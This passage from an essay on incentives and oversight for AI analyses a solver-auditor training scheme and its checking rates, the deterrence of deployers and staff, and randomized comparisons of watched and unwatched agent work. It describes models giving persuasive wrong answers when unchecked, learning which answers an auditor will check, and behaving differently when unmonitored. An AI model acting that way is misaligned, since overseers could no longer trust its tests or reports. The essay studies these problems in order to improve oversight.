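Because a model cannot be fined, some researchers want to build penalties into its training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose training two models together, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers to check. The solver gains some reward for a persuasive wrong answer, because ordinary training can reward plausible guesses, but it loses reward if the auditor catches the error. The auditor earns reward for each wrong answer it catches, loses some for every check, and loses more for each false alarm.

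Let *T* be the solver's gain from a wrong answer, and *G* the gap between its reward for a good answer and its reward when caught. If the auditor checks a share *T*/*G* of the answers, the solver has no reason to prefer either kind. If *T* is 1 and *G* is 5, that share is 20 percent. If later training makes guessing twice as rewarding, *T* doubles and the auditor has to check 40 percent.

The share of good answers equals the auditor's reward for a catch minus the penalty for a check, divided by the reward for a catch plus any extra penalty for a false alarm. With a reward of 2, a penalty of 0.2 per check and no extra penalty for false alarms, 90 percent of answers are good (1.8 / 2).

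| Change | Answers checked | Good answers | Bad answers that go unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% | 8% |
| Double the solver's gap *G* | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Halve the cost of a check | 20% | 95% | 4% |

As in the inspection game between a regulator and a firm, harsher penalties reduce checking without improving conduct, while checks that take fewer resources do improve it. In theory, the rates of checking and cheating are also generally unstable. Once the solver mostly behaves, training teaches the auditor to stop checking, which again rewards the solver for cheating. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards. In their experiments with a small coding model, this cut invented answers by up to 52 percent.

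These audits take place during training, where a developer can check one answer in five. Sparse reviews of deployed agents provide far fewer examples to learn from. The ten reviewers in the first worked example find about one violation every five days, and each violation can at most help to train a later version. A solver might also learn to recognise which answers the auditor will check, in which case training would unintentionally produce the same fault as Volkswagen's software.

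### Who can be deterred

A threat works on people who expect to bear the penalty and can act to avoid it. Zou found the largest pollution gaps in areas with past penalties and in areas with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so can adjust their output.

Large AI developers fit this description best. They know the rules, can pay a fine, and can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model. A large deployer such as a bank usually cannot retrain the model, but it can require approval for payments and remove permissions. Fining a deployer for a fault that only the developer can repair may still lead the deployer to choose a safer product, if it can tell which products are safer.

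Small deployers are harder to deter. Suppose 1,000 small firms break a rule that requires human approval of large payments. If 400 have never heard of the rule and another 200 know it but can't afford a fine, a higher fine can influence at most the remaining 400. Reliable figures on the size of these groups seem to be lacking, so a regulator should gather them before it raises penalties.

Firms that do not know the rule need information more than threats. The regulator could write to them through the companies that sell them their agents. Better still, developers could switch the approval step on by default, so that a firm would comply without knowing the rule and would have to break it deliberately. For firms that cannot pay, a developer could require proof of insurance before letting an agent make large payments. The insurer would then have a reason to check how the firm uses the agent.

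Staff can lose their jobs and sometimes go to prison, but these threats can deter them only from what they know they are doing. The people who ran Anthropic's cybersecurity tests thought the tests were offline, so no penalty for attacking a real company could have deterred them. Requiring them to check the connection before each test might have worked, because skipping a check is a choice. Harsh penalties for honest mistakes would discourage reporting, and the staff who make a mistake are often the only people who can report it.

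### Comparing watched and unwatched work

A regulator could measure the effect of watching on live systems. For each of several hundred deployers, it could randomly pick one week of a month and announce that it will examine that week's logs. After the month ends, it could randomly pick a second week and examine that too. Comparing each deployer's two weeks would reduce the effect of ordinary differences between firms. Deployments whose logs a monitor always reads in full should show no difference between the two weeks, like Zou's daily sites. If they did, something other than the announcement would be affecting the results.

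If 2 percent of transcripts contain a violation in announced weeks and 4 percent in other weeks, the regulator would need about 1,100 transcripts from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent, it would need about 23,500 from each, and an AI monitor would have to do most of the reading. Transcripts from the same firm tend to resemble each other, so the actual numbers would be higher. Deployers would also soon learn to expect a second draw, which would improve their behaviour but make later rounds less informative than the first.

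For models, a developer could take several thousand tasks that agents have already done for customers, rerun them in its test environment, and compare the violation rates. It could also have agents do real tasks with dangerous actions blocked, and truthfully tell a random half of them that no monitor is reading their transcripts. The developer would leave those transcripts unread until the trial ended, then check them for signs that the notice had made the agents suspect a test.

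If firms behave equally well in announced and random weeks, a regulator can trust its scheduled visits and spend less on surprise ones. If agents break more rules in live work than in the reruns, good results before release are not enough to justify wide permissions, and the developer has to check and block actions in live use. If agents break rules at the same rate in both settings across many kinds of task, a small sample of an agent's work becomes much better evidence about the rest.
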